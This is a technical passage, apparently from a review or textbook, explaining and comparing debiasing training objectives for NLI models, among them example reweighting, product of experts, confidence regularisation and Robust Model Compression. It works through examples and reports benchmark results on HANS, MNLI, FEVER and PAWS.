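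An older method, area under the margin, tracks how far the model's score for the given label is above or below its highest score for any other label. It also gives some samples a made-up label, but sets the cut-off at the 99th percentile of their margins, as *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) explains. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) instead looks at how confidence changes during training, and reports that typically only correctly labelled images show confidence in the given label rising faster than confidence in every other label.

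These methods depend on the model at least starting to learn the hard samples. Tu and colleagues found that learning exceptions to the overlap rule in MNLI can take far more than the usual three to five epochs. During ordinary fine-tuning, the model's prediction could therefore disagree with an exception's label at every epoch, as it does with a mislabelled sample's. A filter for labelling errors might then delete some of the few training samples on which the shortcut fails.

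## Training objectives that discount shortcut samples

Once every training sample has a score for how easily a model can answer it using a shortcut, a training objective can use that score in three ways. It can give shortcut samples less weight in the loss. It can combine the main model's prediction with a bias-only model's, so the main model has little left to learn from those samples. Or it can keep them at full weight but lower the confidence the model is trained to reach on them.

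The pairs about the judge and the doctor show how these approaches differ. The judge pair is a shortcut sample labelled "entailment". The doctor pair is a hard sample labelled "neutral", because the doctor may or may not also have paid the actor. In both pairs every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, so a bias-only model whose only input is word overlap makes the same prediction for each. Suppose it gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Suppose also that the main model has learned the overlap rule early in training and gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for both pairs.

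With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the gradient raises the correct label's score in proportion to $1-p_y$, which is 0.4 for the judge pair and 0.8 for the doctor pair. One hard sample therefore already has twice the effect of one shortcut sample, but the shortcut samples have a larger total effect because they are far more numerous.

### Smaller weights

Example reweighting multiplies each sample's loss by one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label, $b_y$:

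$$L = -(1-b_y)\log p_y$$

The weight does not depend on the main model, so multiplying a sample's loss by it multiplies the gradient by the same amount. The judge pair, the shortcut sample, gets a weight of 0.2 and a weighted gradient of 0.08. The doctor pair, the hard sample, gets a weight of 0.9 and a weighted gradient of 0.72, so it now has nine times the effect of the judge pair.

In the earlier example of 100 samples with two labels, a shortcut was right 90 times and wrong 10 times, and a model that used only the shortcut did best by giving the shortcut's label a probability of 0.9. If the bias-only model also gives that label 0.9, the 90 shortcut samples have a total weight of $90 \times 0.1 = 9$ and the 10 hard samples have $10 \times 0.9 = 9$. The best probability is then 0.5, so the shortcut no longer lowers the loss.

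This balance depends on the bias-only model being well calibrated. If it were overconfident and gave the label a probability of 0.99, the totals would be 0.9 and 9.9, and the main model would do best by predicting the opposite of the shortcut about 92% of the time.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used reweighting as a baseline for more elaborate methods. Reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 69.2% and lowered its MNLI accuracy from 84.2% to 83.5%. None of their own methods did better on HANS, though they warn that HANS results varied a lot between runs.

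Reweighting did worse on a cue that only rules out an answer. Clark and colleagues added a token to MNLI hypotheses that named the correct label 3% of the time, which leaves two likely labels out of three. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every sample, so the weights were nearly equal and had little effect. On test data with random tokens, an older recurrent model scored 68.1% with ordinary training and 70.4% with reweighting, compared with 78.9% when it was trained on random tokens.

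Focal loss, an older method, needs no bias-only model. As *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) explains, it weights each sample by $(1-p_y)^\gamma$, where $p_y$ is the main model's own probability and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Anything the model already answers confidently loses weight, including an exception that it has memorised. Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, replaced $p_y$ in the weight with the bias-only model's probability:

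$$L = -(1-b_y)^\gamma \log p_y$$

Mahabadi and colleagues call this debiased focal loss. With $\gamma = 1$ it is the same as example reweighting. Their default of $\gamma = 2$ gives the judge pair a weight of 0.04 and the doctor pair 0.81. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 61.9% to 69.3%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 84.0%. With $\gamma = 3$, accuracy was 72.0% on HANS and 82.8% on MNLI, but they chose that value by looking at HANS results, so it is weaker evidence of how the method would perform on an unknown test.

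A higher $\gamma$ can also overcorrect. In the 100-sample example, $\gamma = 2$ gives the shortcut samples a total weight of 0.9 and the hard samples 8.1. The loss-minimising probability for the shortcut's label drops to 0.1, even though the bias-only model is perfectly calibrated.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a cruder weight that does not require a hand-made detector. They first train an ordinary model for a limited number of steps and collect the training samples it gets wrong, the error set $E$. They then train a final model with

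$$L = \lambda_{up}\sum_{i \in E}\ell_i + \sum_{i \notin E}\ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on one sample. In practice, each sample in the error set appears $\lambda_{up}$ times per epoch. Stopping the first model early matters, because a model that has memorised the training data leaves the error set empty. If $\lambda_{up}$ is 5 and the first model follows the overlap rule, the doctor pair counts five times and the judge pair once.

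Its developers tested the method on two image datasets, on MNLI with negation words as the shortcut, and on a dataset of toxic online comments. They divided the samples into groups, mostly by label and by whether the shortcut was present, and measured accuracy on the group where the model did worst. On average, this worst-group accuracy was 16.2 points higher than with ordinary training, while overall accuracy was 4.2 points lower. The gain closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and a method that uses the group label of every training sample.

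Just Train Twice still needs some knowledge of the shortcut. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues tuned its settings, including $\lambda_{up}$ and the length of the first run, on a validation set with group labels, and found those labels essential. The error set also includes mislabelled samples, so the second run trains on the wrong labels several times per epoch.

### Training together with a bias-only model

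A product of experts multiplies the main model's probabilities by the bias-only model's and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{b_k\,p_k}{\sum_j b_j\,p_j}, \qquad L = -\log \hat{p}_y$$

Training computes the loss from this combined prediction but updates only the main model, which makes predictions alone at test time. Clark and colleagues, Mahabadi and colleagues, and He, Zha and Wang all applied the idea to NLI at about the same time, the last group in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019).

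The push on the correct label's score is now $1-\hat{p}_y$. For the judge pair, the combined probability of entailment is $0.48/0.52 = 0.92$, which leaves a push of 0.08. For the doctor pair, the combined probability of the correct label is 0.04, so the push is 0.96, compared with 0.8 in ordinary training. It is larger because the bias-only model shifts the combined prediction towards the wrong label, which the main model has to offset.

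He, Zha and Wang showed what this adds to the ordinary loss by writing out the logarithm:

$$-\log\hat{p}_y = -\log p_y - \log b_y + \log\sum_k b_k\,p_k$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary loss, and the second does not depend on the main model. The last term is small when the two models favour different labels, so it penalises the main model for agreeing with the bias-only one. If the bias-only model is certain and correct, the gradient is zero, so the main model learns nothing from the sample. If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, the gradient is the same as that of the ordinary loss.

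Because the formula uses all of the bias-only model's probabilities, it can handle the cue that only rules out a label. The product scored 77.3% on that test, close to the 78.9% from training on random tokens. But the method assumes that the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the label. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption by adding a second token that showed whether the first was reliable. The main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model on samples where the first token was unreliable. It gave the label indicated by that token an average probability of 22.5%, whereas a model that ignored the token would have given it about 33%.

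Their solution, the learned-mixin, lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each sample:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\log b\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is a non-negative number computed from the main model's last hidden layer. When it is 1, the result is the ordinary product, and when it is 0, the bias-only model has no effect. In the test with two tokens, $g$ was about 0 when the first token was unreliable and averaged 1.91 otherwise. Accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for the ordinary product and 63.2% for ordinary training.

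This extra freedom lets the model set $g$ near zero everywhere and learn the shortcut itself. Clark and colleagues saw this on Adversarial SQuAD, a question-answering test with misleading sentences added to the passages. The average $g$ was 0.13, and the F1 score of 42.3% was no better than the 42.5% from ordinary training. They then added a penalty on the entropy of $\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\log b)$, which discourages the model from ignoring the bias-only model. The average $g$ rose to 5.16 and F1 to 51.8%, though F1 on ordinary questions fell from 80.6% to 75.9%.

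Clark and colleagues chose the strength of this penalty using the test sets, and it ranged from 0.005 to 2 across tasks. On HANS, the learned-mixin scored 64.0% without the penalty and 66.2% with it, both below the simple product's 67.9%.

An objective of this kind can correct only for shortcuts that the bias-only model detects. When Mahabadi and colleagues used a hypothesis-only detector, BERT improved on hard MNLI samples but not on HANS. Its HANS accuracy was 60.4% with product of experts and 60.6% with debiased focal loss, compared with 61.9% for ordinary training. Adding a word-overlap detector raised HANS accuracy to 68.0% and 69.1%, respectively, and kept most of the improvement on the hard MNLI samples.

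He, Zha and Wang trained BERT for eight epochs with their objective and four with the ordinary loss, because their objective converged slowly. Tu and colleagues found that longer training alone improves accuracy on HANS, so part of a gain measured this way may come from the extra epochs.

The name "product of experts" has since become attached to a different method. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, does not multiply any predictions. He weights each sample's loss by

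$$w_i = \frac{1}{c_i^{\lambda} + \epsilon}, \qquad c_i = \max_k b_{i,k}$$

and divides by the average weight. These are inverse-confidence weights, and $c_i$ is the hypothesis-only model's confidence in whatever label it predicts, right or wrong. A bias-only model that gives the judge and doctor pairs the same prediction therefore gives them the same weight. The method discounts exceptions to a cue as heavily as the samples that support it, whereas example reweighting gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.2.

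Mathew reports that SNLI accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Mathew lists weights of 2.74 and 0.27 for samples with confidences of 0.38 and 0.91, a tenfold difference, but with his setting of $\lambda = 1.5$ the formula gives at most a 3.7-fold difference. The paper also gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%. The higher figure cannot be right, because models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% must both be correct, and so agree, on at least 46.8% of samples, which is more than the reported 45.0%. Mathew labels the comparison of different values of $\lambda$ as simulated.

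### Softer targets

Confidence regularisation, which Utama and colleagues introduced in *Mind the Trade-off*, uses distillation with a teacher and student of the same size. They fine-tune the teacher in the ordinary way, then soften its output probabilities $p^T$ using the bias-only model's probability for the correct label:

$$s_k = \frac{(p^T_k)^{1-b_y}}{\sum_j (p^T_j)^{1-b_y}}$$

The teacher's probabilities are unchanged when $b_y$ is 0 and move towards equal values as $b_y$ approaches 1. The student learns from these softened probabilities $s_k$ with the loss $-\sum_k s_k\log p_k$, where $p_k$ are the student's own probabilities.

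Raising probabilities to a power and rescaling them is the same as dividing the teacher's scores by a temperature before the softmax. Since $p^T_k$ is proportional to $e^{z_k}$, its power $(p^T_k)^{1-b_y}$ is proportional to $e^{(1-b_y)z_k}$, so the temperature is

$$T = \frac{1}{1-b_y}$$

Temperature scaling for calibration uses one temperature for the whole dataset, while this method sets one for each sample.

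| Power | Temperature | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The judge pair has $b_y = 0.8$, so if the teacher gives it the probabilities in the first row, its target is the last row. The push on a label's score is now the target minus the student's probability, which for entailment is $0.52 - 0.6 = -0.08$. The student's probability is above the target, so training on this sample lowers its score for entailment. If the probability were below 0.52, training on the same sample would raise the score.

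For the doctor pair, the power is 0.9. If the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the target is still 0.93 and the push is 0.73. But if the teacher follows the overlap rule and gives entailment 0.95, the target for entailment is 0.93, and the student learns the mistake with almost no softening. The loss function that Utama and colleagues use does not include the correct labels, which could counteract this. Tu and colleagues found that BERT needs many epochs to fit the exceptions to the overlap rule, so an ordinary teacher could well get some of them wrong.

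The next table compares the objectives on the two pairs. Its last column uses the 100 samples and gives the best probability, under each objective, for a model that uses only the shortcut to assign to the shortcut's label. For Just Train Twice, $\lambda_{up}$ is 5 and the first model gets only the 10 hard samples wrong. For confidence regularisation, the teacher has memorised all 100 samples and gives each correct label 0.99.

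| Objective | Push, judge pair | Push, doctor pair | Best probability for the shortcut's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Example reweighting | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Debiased focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.40 | 4.00 | 0.64 |
| Product of experts | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Confidence regularisation | −0.08 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Lower confidence in the shortcut makes it easier for other evidence to change the answer. At a probability of 0.90, another feature must shift the difference between the two labels' scores by more than 2.2 to reverse the prediction, compared with about 0.2 at a probability of 0.55.

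### Results for confidence regularisation

In *Mind the Trade-off*, confidence regularisation raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1%, averaged over five runs, and MNLI accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. The learned-mixin maintained MNLI accuracy but reached only 64.9% on HANS.

Almost all the improvement came from two of the three versions of the overlap rule. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5% where the hypothesis is a run of consecutive words from the premise, and from 57.9% to 67.2% where it is a complete grammatical unit. For hypotheses that rearrange the premise's words, like the doctor pair, it rose only from 72.4% to 73.3%.

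Utama and colleagues also measured how much of the gain came from distillation alone. A student trained on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities scored 64.4% on HANS, so 3.3 of the 8 points did not require shortcut scores. A model that used the softened probability of the correct label only as a loss weight scored 65.3%.

LTGR, the objective that Du and colleagues built on their word statistics, shows a similar pattern. It softens the teacher's probabilities with the same formula, but replaces $b_y$ with a shortcut score based on influential words and early learning. It also keeps the correct label in the loss:

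$$L = (1-\alpha)\,H(y,p) + \alpha\,H(s,p), \qquad \alpha = 0.8$$

Here $H$ is cross-entropy and $\alpha$ is the share of the loss that comes from the softened teacher. LTGR raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.2% to 58.0%, and on hard MNLI samples from 75.4% to 77.1%, without lowering accuracy on ordinary MNLI. The low starting accuracy on HANS is probably due to the extra network on top of BERT.

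When Du and colleagues assigned the shortcut scores to samples at random, HANS accuracy still rose to 55.3%, more than half of the improvement with the real scores. But on the hard MNLI samples, random scores gave 73.7% accuracy, lower than ordinary training. Accurate scores clearly matter on those samples, but a gain on HANS alone is weak evidence that a method has found the right samples to soften.

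LTGR also reduced the effect of the planted quotation mark, which had made DistilBERT answer "entailment" every time. When every test sample had the mark, the model trained with LTGR correctly labelled only 30% of contradictions and 18% of neutral samples.

### What is lost by discounting

Down-weighting a sample also reduces what else a model can learn from it. The judge pair, for example, contains a passive sentence that could help a model learn to identify who paid whom. With a weight of 0.2, or a bias-only model that already supplies the answer, the main model gets little training signal from the pair. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their methods effectively shrink the training set, and say that a better method would make the model solve these samples without the shortcut.

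Confidence regularisation keeps every sample at full weight, so a student that is unsure about the judge pair still learns from it. The softened target limits how confident the student should become, but not how it arrives at its prediction. The student can reach 0.52 by relying weakly on the overlap rule, without learning anything about passive sentences.

Discounting can also lower in-distribution accuracy, because the shortcut works on the ordinary test set. But confidence regularisation and LTGR both kept BERT's accuracy on MNLI in the experiments above. Utama and colleagues found that their product-of-experts model lost accuracy largely on samples that the bias-only model could answer. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored the original accuracy but also brought back the poor results on HANS.

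Accuracy on the full test set can fall much more for weaker models. Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT and InferSent, an older sentence encoder, on SNLI with debiased focal loss. BERT gained 2.5 points on hard samples and lost 1.0 on the full test set, while InferSent gained 4.1 and lost 10.7.

The results on FEVER and QQP in *Mind the Trade-off* show how the balance changes between tasks. All figures are accuracies in percent.

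| Objective | FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 | QQP duplicates | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 85.8 | 57.9 | 64.4 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
| Product of experts | 83.3 | 61.7 | 65.5 | 80.8 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 83.1 | 60.4 | 64.9 | 77.5 | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| Confidence regularisation | 86.4 | 60.5 | 66.2 | 85.0 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

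On FEVER, confidence regularisation improved all three scores. On PAWS, it kept most of its accuracy on duplicates, but its accuracy on non-duplicates rose by only 10 points. The average of the two PAWS accuracies rose from 53.4% to 55.4%, where a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The product of experts raised this average to 60.5%, so that model became better at telling the classes apart, as well as more likely to answer "non-duplicate". However, its accuracy on ordinary QQP duplicates fell by 7.6 points.

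QQP is difficult for every method because the bias-only model assigns the correct label a probability above 0.8 on over half of the training pairs. Reweighting would give each of these pairs less than a fifth of its normal weight. Softening gives them less certain targets. If the teacher's confidence is 0.99, the target is 0.71 at $b_y = 0.8$ and 0.56 at $b_y = 0.95$. Utama and colleagues think such targets give the student too little to learn from.

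Adding samples that contradict the shortcut helped. When the training data included 2,500 PAWS pairs, confidence regularisation reached 77.1% on the remaining PAWS pairs, compared with 71.6% for ordinary training.

Softer targets also improved calibration on MNLI, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 9.0 to 5.4 points, even though they are by design less confident than the teacher's predictions. The product of experts reduced the gap to 7.7, and the learned-mixin increased it to 9.9.

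### Objectives for unknown shortcuts

All three approaches can use a detector not designed for a particular shortcut. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama and colleagues put the probabilities from their shallow model, a BERT fine-tuned on a small sample, into the same formulas. They call this self-debiasing. The table gives accuracy for MNLI, HANS and FEVER, and F1 for each class of PAWS.

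| Objective | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 84.5 | 61.5 | 85.6 | 63.1 | 48.7 | 17.6 |
| Example reweighting | 81.4 | 68.6 | 87.2 | 65.6 | 43.7 | 69.9 |
| Product of experts | 80.7 | 68.5 | 85.4 | 65.3 | 44.1 | 69.4 |
| Confidence regularisation | 83.9 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 66.1 | 49.2 | 33.1 |

The improvements on HANS are about as large as with detectors built for word overlap, but performance on MNLI drops more, by 3.1 points with reweighting and 3.8 with the product of experts. The shallow model learns several shortcuts, and probably some of the real task, so it discounts more of the data. With confidence regularisation, MNLI performance drops by only 0.6 points.

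On PAWS, reweighting and the product of experts greatly improved F1 for non-duplicates but lowered F1 for duplicates by about 5 points. That drop understates how many duplicates the models missed, because they also wrongly labelled far fewer pairs as duplicates, which raised precision and partly offset the fall in recall. On ordinary QQP, the product of experts lowered F1 for duplicates from 87.9 to 77.4.

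To recover some of this loss, Utama and colleagues gradually weaken the discount during training, a step they call annealing. At training step $t$ out of $T$, they replace the shallow model's probabilities with

$$b_k^{(t)} = \frac{b_k^{\alpha_t}}{\sum_j b_j^{\alpha_t}}, \qquad \alpha_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T}(1-a)$$

The power $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to a chosen minimum $a$. With their setting of $a = 0.8$, a probability of 0.8 for the judge pair ends up at 0.73, and its weight under example reweighting rises from 0.20 to 0.27. With $a = 0$, the shallow model's probabilities would be uniform by the end, and every sample would count equally.

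Annealing improved the product of experts by 1.2 points on MNLI and raised its F1 on QQP duplicates to 80.7, but lowered its HANS accuracy from 68.5% to 66.8%. With reweighting, annealing raised HANS accuracy slightly, to 69.7%. When Utama and colleagues tried lower values of $a$ with reweighting on QQP, the trade-off stayed reasonable down to 0.6. At 0, PAWS results fell back to those of ordinary training, so a model can apparently pick up the shortcut late in training if the objective starts to reward it again.

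Debiasing a model without specifying the shortcut may help it on other datasets. With confidence regularisation, the self-debiased model beat ordinary BERT on all four of the other NLI datasets tested, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. A model corrected only for word overlap improved on two of them and got slightly worse on the other two.

### Changing the labels or the input

In *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding*, He, Deng and colleagues (2023) change the correct labels instead of the teacher's probabilities. Their method, soft label encoding (SoftLE), adds a "dummy" label to the task. If an ordinary teacher answers a sample with more than 0.9 confidence, they move part of the correct label's probability, $s$, to the dummy, so a neutral sample in MNLI has the target $(0, 1-s, 0, s)$. They use ordinary labels for the first two epochs and ignore the dummy at test time.

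The method raised HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 68.1%, but MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.2%. It did better on FEVER, gaining 1.9 points on ordinary data, 5.2 on the first symmetric set and 4.7 on the second.

A trained teacher's high confidence is a poor sign of a shortcut. On FEVER, the teacher's confidence passed the 0.9 threshold on more than 90% of ordinary samples and around 80% of samples in the symmetric sets, where the shortcut fails. SoftLE therefore softens the targets of nearly all samples, by an amount that depends on that confidence. Removing the dummy label from a target and rescaling the rest returns the correct label's probability to 1, so the method does not teach the model to consider the other real labels more likely.

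Divergence-based regularisation changes the input. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, use integrated gradients to find the three words that contribute most to a prediction. They then mask these words in some samples and penalise the model if its prediction changes:

$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda\, JSD\big(p(x), p(x_{masked})\big)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, $JSD$, is a symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A small network that takes only the three words as input determines how often each sample is masked. The more its probabilities vary between labels, the more likely the sample is to be masked.

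DBR reached 68.6% on HANS, compared with 62.4% for ordinary BERT, while MNLI accuracy stayed at 84.5%. Accuracy on hard MNLI samples rose from 77.0% to 78.8%. Masking the influential words in every sample gave slightly worse results, which fits the concern that these words often carry meaning the model needs.

The network that chooses what to mask scored 97% on MNLI from three words per sample, compared with 54% for a hypothesis-only classifier. It receives those words as BERT encodings, which may already contain information about the rest of the sentences, and the method uses the correct label to select them. The network's confidence may therefore be a poor indicator of shortcuts. Li, Tang and colleagues also trained their model for 12 epochs and do not say how long they trained the BERT baseline. If they trained the baseline for only the usual three or four, part of DBR's improvement on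 HANS may come from the longer training.

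## Robust Model Compression: softening the teacher by sample uncertainty

Confidence regularisation uses a bias-only model to determine which targets to soften. Robust Model Compression (RMC) instead uses the loss variance of each sample, and trains a pruned or distilled model on the softened targets. Du, Mukherjee and colleagues proposed RMC in *What do Compressed Large Language Models Forget?* (2021). This is the compression study that Du and colleagues published under a different title in May 2023.

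### The two stages

The first stage gives each training sample a difficulty degree $d_i$ between $\alpha$ and 1, based on how much its loss varies across five pruned versions of BERT. The second stage trains the compressed model.

1. Fine-tune a full BERT-base on the task in the ordinary way. This is the teacher.
2. Raise the teacher's probabilities for each sample to the power $d_i$ and rescale them to add up to 1. The result is the soft target $s_i$.
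3. Train the compressed model with the loss

$$L_i = 0.1\,H(y_i, p_i) + 0.9\,D_{KL}(s_i\,\|\,p_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label, $p_i$ the compressed model's probabilities and $H$ the cross-entropy.

Pruned models go through step 3 during pruning, so the soft targets also influence which weights are kept. MiniLM is already at its final size, so step 3 replaces its ordinary fine-tuning. It was first distilled from BERT on general text only, so RMC adds a second distillation, from a teacher that has learned the task and probably its shortcuts too.

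Step 2 uses the softening rule that Utama and colleagues introduced for confidence regularisation and that LTGR also uses, but with $d_i$ in place of $1-b_y$ as the exponent. RMC takes the exponent from a new source and keeps it from dropping below $\alpha$, whereas in the two earlier methods it can approach 0. Du and colleagues added this limit to avoid softening the targets too much.

There is independent evidence that a less confident teacher produces a less confident student. *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (Sultan, 2023) compared distillation with label smoothing, which lowers the target for the correct label by the same amount on every sample. On four text classification tasks, the two methods usually moved the student's confidence in opposite directions, and students inherited the teacher's confidence along with its knowledge. Cheng and colleagues also found that distilled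 models tend to make more confident predictions than models of the same size trained without a teacher. Plain distillation could therefore worsen overconfidence on shortcut samples.

### One sample from start to finish

The pair about the judge and the actor has the label "entailment", which the overlap rule predicts correctly. If the five pruned models have losses between 0.05 and 0.11 on this pair, and no training sample has a smaller variance, then its difficulty degree is 0.5 on MNLI, where $\alpha$ is 0.5.

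If the teacher gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, a power of 0.5 softens them to 0.76, 0.16 and 0.08.

The loss in step 3 has two terms, but together they amount to a single target. The Kullback–Leibler divergence equals $H(s_i,p_i)$ minus the entropy of $s_i$, and that entropy does not depend on the student. Up to a constant, the loss is therefore the cross-entropy with the target

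$$t_i = 0.1\,y_i + 0.9\,s_i$$

For the judge pair, this gives target probabilities of 0.79, 0.14 and 0.07. If the student gives entailment a probability of 0.6, the gradient on that label's score has magnitude 0.19, compared with 0.40 under the ordinary loss. The gradient is zero when the student's probability reaches 0.79.

For a hard sample, the target also depends on whether the teacher is right. The doctor pair is labelled "neutral", but the overlap rule predicts entailment. The table shows the pair's target in four cases. In each case, the teacher assigns a probability of 0.95 to either neutral or entailment, 0.04 to the other, and 0.01 to contradiction.

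| Losses of the five pruned models | Teacher's answer | Degree | Target for neutral | Target for entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary widely | Neutral (right) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Vary widely | Entailment (wrong) | 1 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Always high | Neutral (right) | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Always high | Entailment (wrong) | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.69 |

The method is designed for the case in the first row. In the second, it correctly identifies a hard sample but then trains the student to repeat the teacher's mistake, because the correct label contributes only a tenth of the target. The correct label gets the highest target only if its softened probability is within about 0.11 of that of the teacher's top label. LTGR gives the label a fifth of the loss, which allows a difference of up to 0.25.

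In the last two rows, every pruned model gets the sample wrong, so RMC treats it as a shortcut sample and softens the teacher's target. This weakens a good target if the teacher has memorised the right answer, but if the teacher is also wrong, it reduces the weight on the wrong answer.

Softening never changes how the teacher ranks the labels. On nearly all training samples, RMC therefore trains the compressed model to give the same answer as an ordinary BERT, but with different confidence. Any improvement on HANS must come from how this change in confidence affects the features the compressed model learns.

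### How Du and colleagues chose the settings

Du and colleagues used the OOD tests only for the final evaluation. To choose $\alpha$, they calculated the loss variance of each sample in the in-distribution development set, split the samples into easy (low variance) and hard (high variance), and compared how well models did on the two groups. They chose a different $\alpha$ for each task because, they say, some datasets are more biased than others. They used the same distillation loss weight, 0.9, for all tasks.

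Unlike Just Train Twice, this procedure needs no group labels. But the choice of $\alpha$ depends on the same variance estimate as the training. An exception that all five pruned models get wrong counts as easy both in training and when choosing $\alpha$, so this check cannot reveal the error. The difference between the two groups can also shrink because a model gets worse on the easy group.

The floor has a large effect on the targets. The next table compares the final target at the floor with the target at a degree of 0.9, which Du and colleagues used for a baseline that softens every sample equally. Both targets are for a hypothetical teacher that gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest evenly among the other labels.

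| Task | $\alpha$ | Highest temperature | Target at the floor | Target at degree 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.5 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| FEVER | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| QQP | 0.2 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

### Results at 40% sparsity

Du and colleagues compared RMC with five baselines: ordinary fine-tuning, distillation from the unsoftened teacher, global smoothing (distillation with a degree of 0.9 for every sample), focal loss with $\gamma = 2$, and Just Train Twice. For Just Train Twice, they trained the compressed model with double weight on the samples that a full-size BERT got wrong. For both focal loss and Just Train Twice, they rescaled the weights to average 1 so that discounting samples would not also reduce the total training signal.

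Du and colleagues trained every compressed model for five epochs, so longer training of the final model cannot explain RMC's gains, though it might explain those of some earlier methods. The comparison still slightly favours RMC, because they tuned $\alpha$ for each task but kept the baselines' settings fixed.

The table shows accuracy in percent for BERT pruned to 40% sparsity, first on the five OOD tests, then on the three development sets. The last column is the average relative bias over the three tasks, where lower is better and full BERT is 1.

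| Method | HANS | Symmetric, v1 | Symmetric, v2 | PAWS-Wiki | PAWS-QQP | MNLI | FEVER | QQP | Relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT, ordinary | 59.8 | 58.9 | 64.5 | 48.9 | 34.7 | 84.2 | 86.2 | 90.9 | 1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.7 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 46.6 | 32.4 | 84.0 | 86.4 | 90.5 | 1.101 |
| Distillation | 56.2 | 58.4 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 33.2 | 84.1 | 86.3 | 90.5 | 1.063 |
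| Global smoothing | 56.5 | 60.7 | 65.8 | 47.2 | 33.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 1.036 |
| Focal loss | 56.7 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 46.2 | 32.1 | 84.0 | 86.4 | 90.7 | 1.054 |
| Just Train Twice | 56.3 | 58.1 | 64.9 | 47.3 | 33.7 | 83.8 | 86.2 | 90.4 | 1.057 |
| RMC | 58.6 | 61.9 | 66.4 | 47.6 | 34.3 | 84.2 | 86.1 | 90.4 | 0.990 |

RMC has the best score on all five OOD tests. On HANS it raises accuracy from 54.7% to 58.6%, so the pruned model keeps 88% of full BERT's margin over chance, compared with 48% after ordinary fine-tuning. Du and colleagues also tested other sparsity levels on MNLI, and RMC beat ordinary fine-tuning on HANS at all of them.

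Measured by relative bias, the pruned model is less biased than full BERT only on FEVER, where the value is 0.897. The values on MNLI and QQP are 1.049 and 1.023, so the average is below 1 only because of FEVER. On HANS, the pruned model still scores 1.2 points below full BERT.

Full BERT is also a weak baseline, because it had only ordinary training. Utama and colleagues trained a full-size BERT with the same softening rule and a word-overlap detector, and it reached 69.1% on HANS. Du and colleagues' experiments show that a better objective can offset much of the damage from compression. But they report no RMC result for a full-size model, so it is unclear whether a compressed model would still lag behind a full model trained the same way.

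The choice of which weights to keep also matters. RMC changes the loss but still removes the smallest weights. Liu and colleagues used HANS training samples to choose a subnetwork of pretrained BERT, then fine-tuned it with the ordinary loss. At 50% sparsity, the subnetwork scored nearly 90% on HANS. This method requires data that contradicts the shortcut, and RMC does not use such data.

### Results with MiniLM

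The improvement on HANS was larger for MiniLM, which started from a lower score.

| Method | HANS | Symmetric, v1 | Symmetric, v2 | PAWS-Wiki | PAWS-QQP | MNLI | FEVER | QQP | Relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.4 | 53.4 | 60.7 | 46.8 | 31.0 | 83.1 | 84.2 | 89.9 | 1.162 |
| Distillation | 53.7 | 56.5 | 61.0 | 46.7 | 31.8 | 83.1 | 83.8 | 89.6 | 1.103 |
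| Global smoothing | 53.8 | 56.9 | 62.1 | 46.8 | 32.2 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 1.085 |
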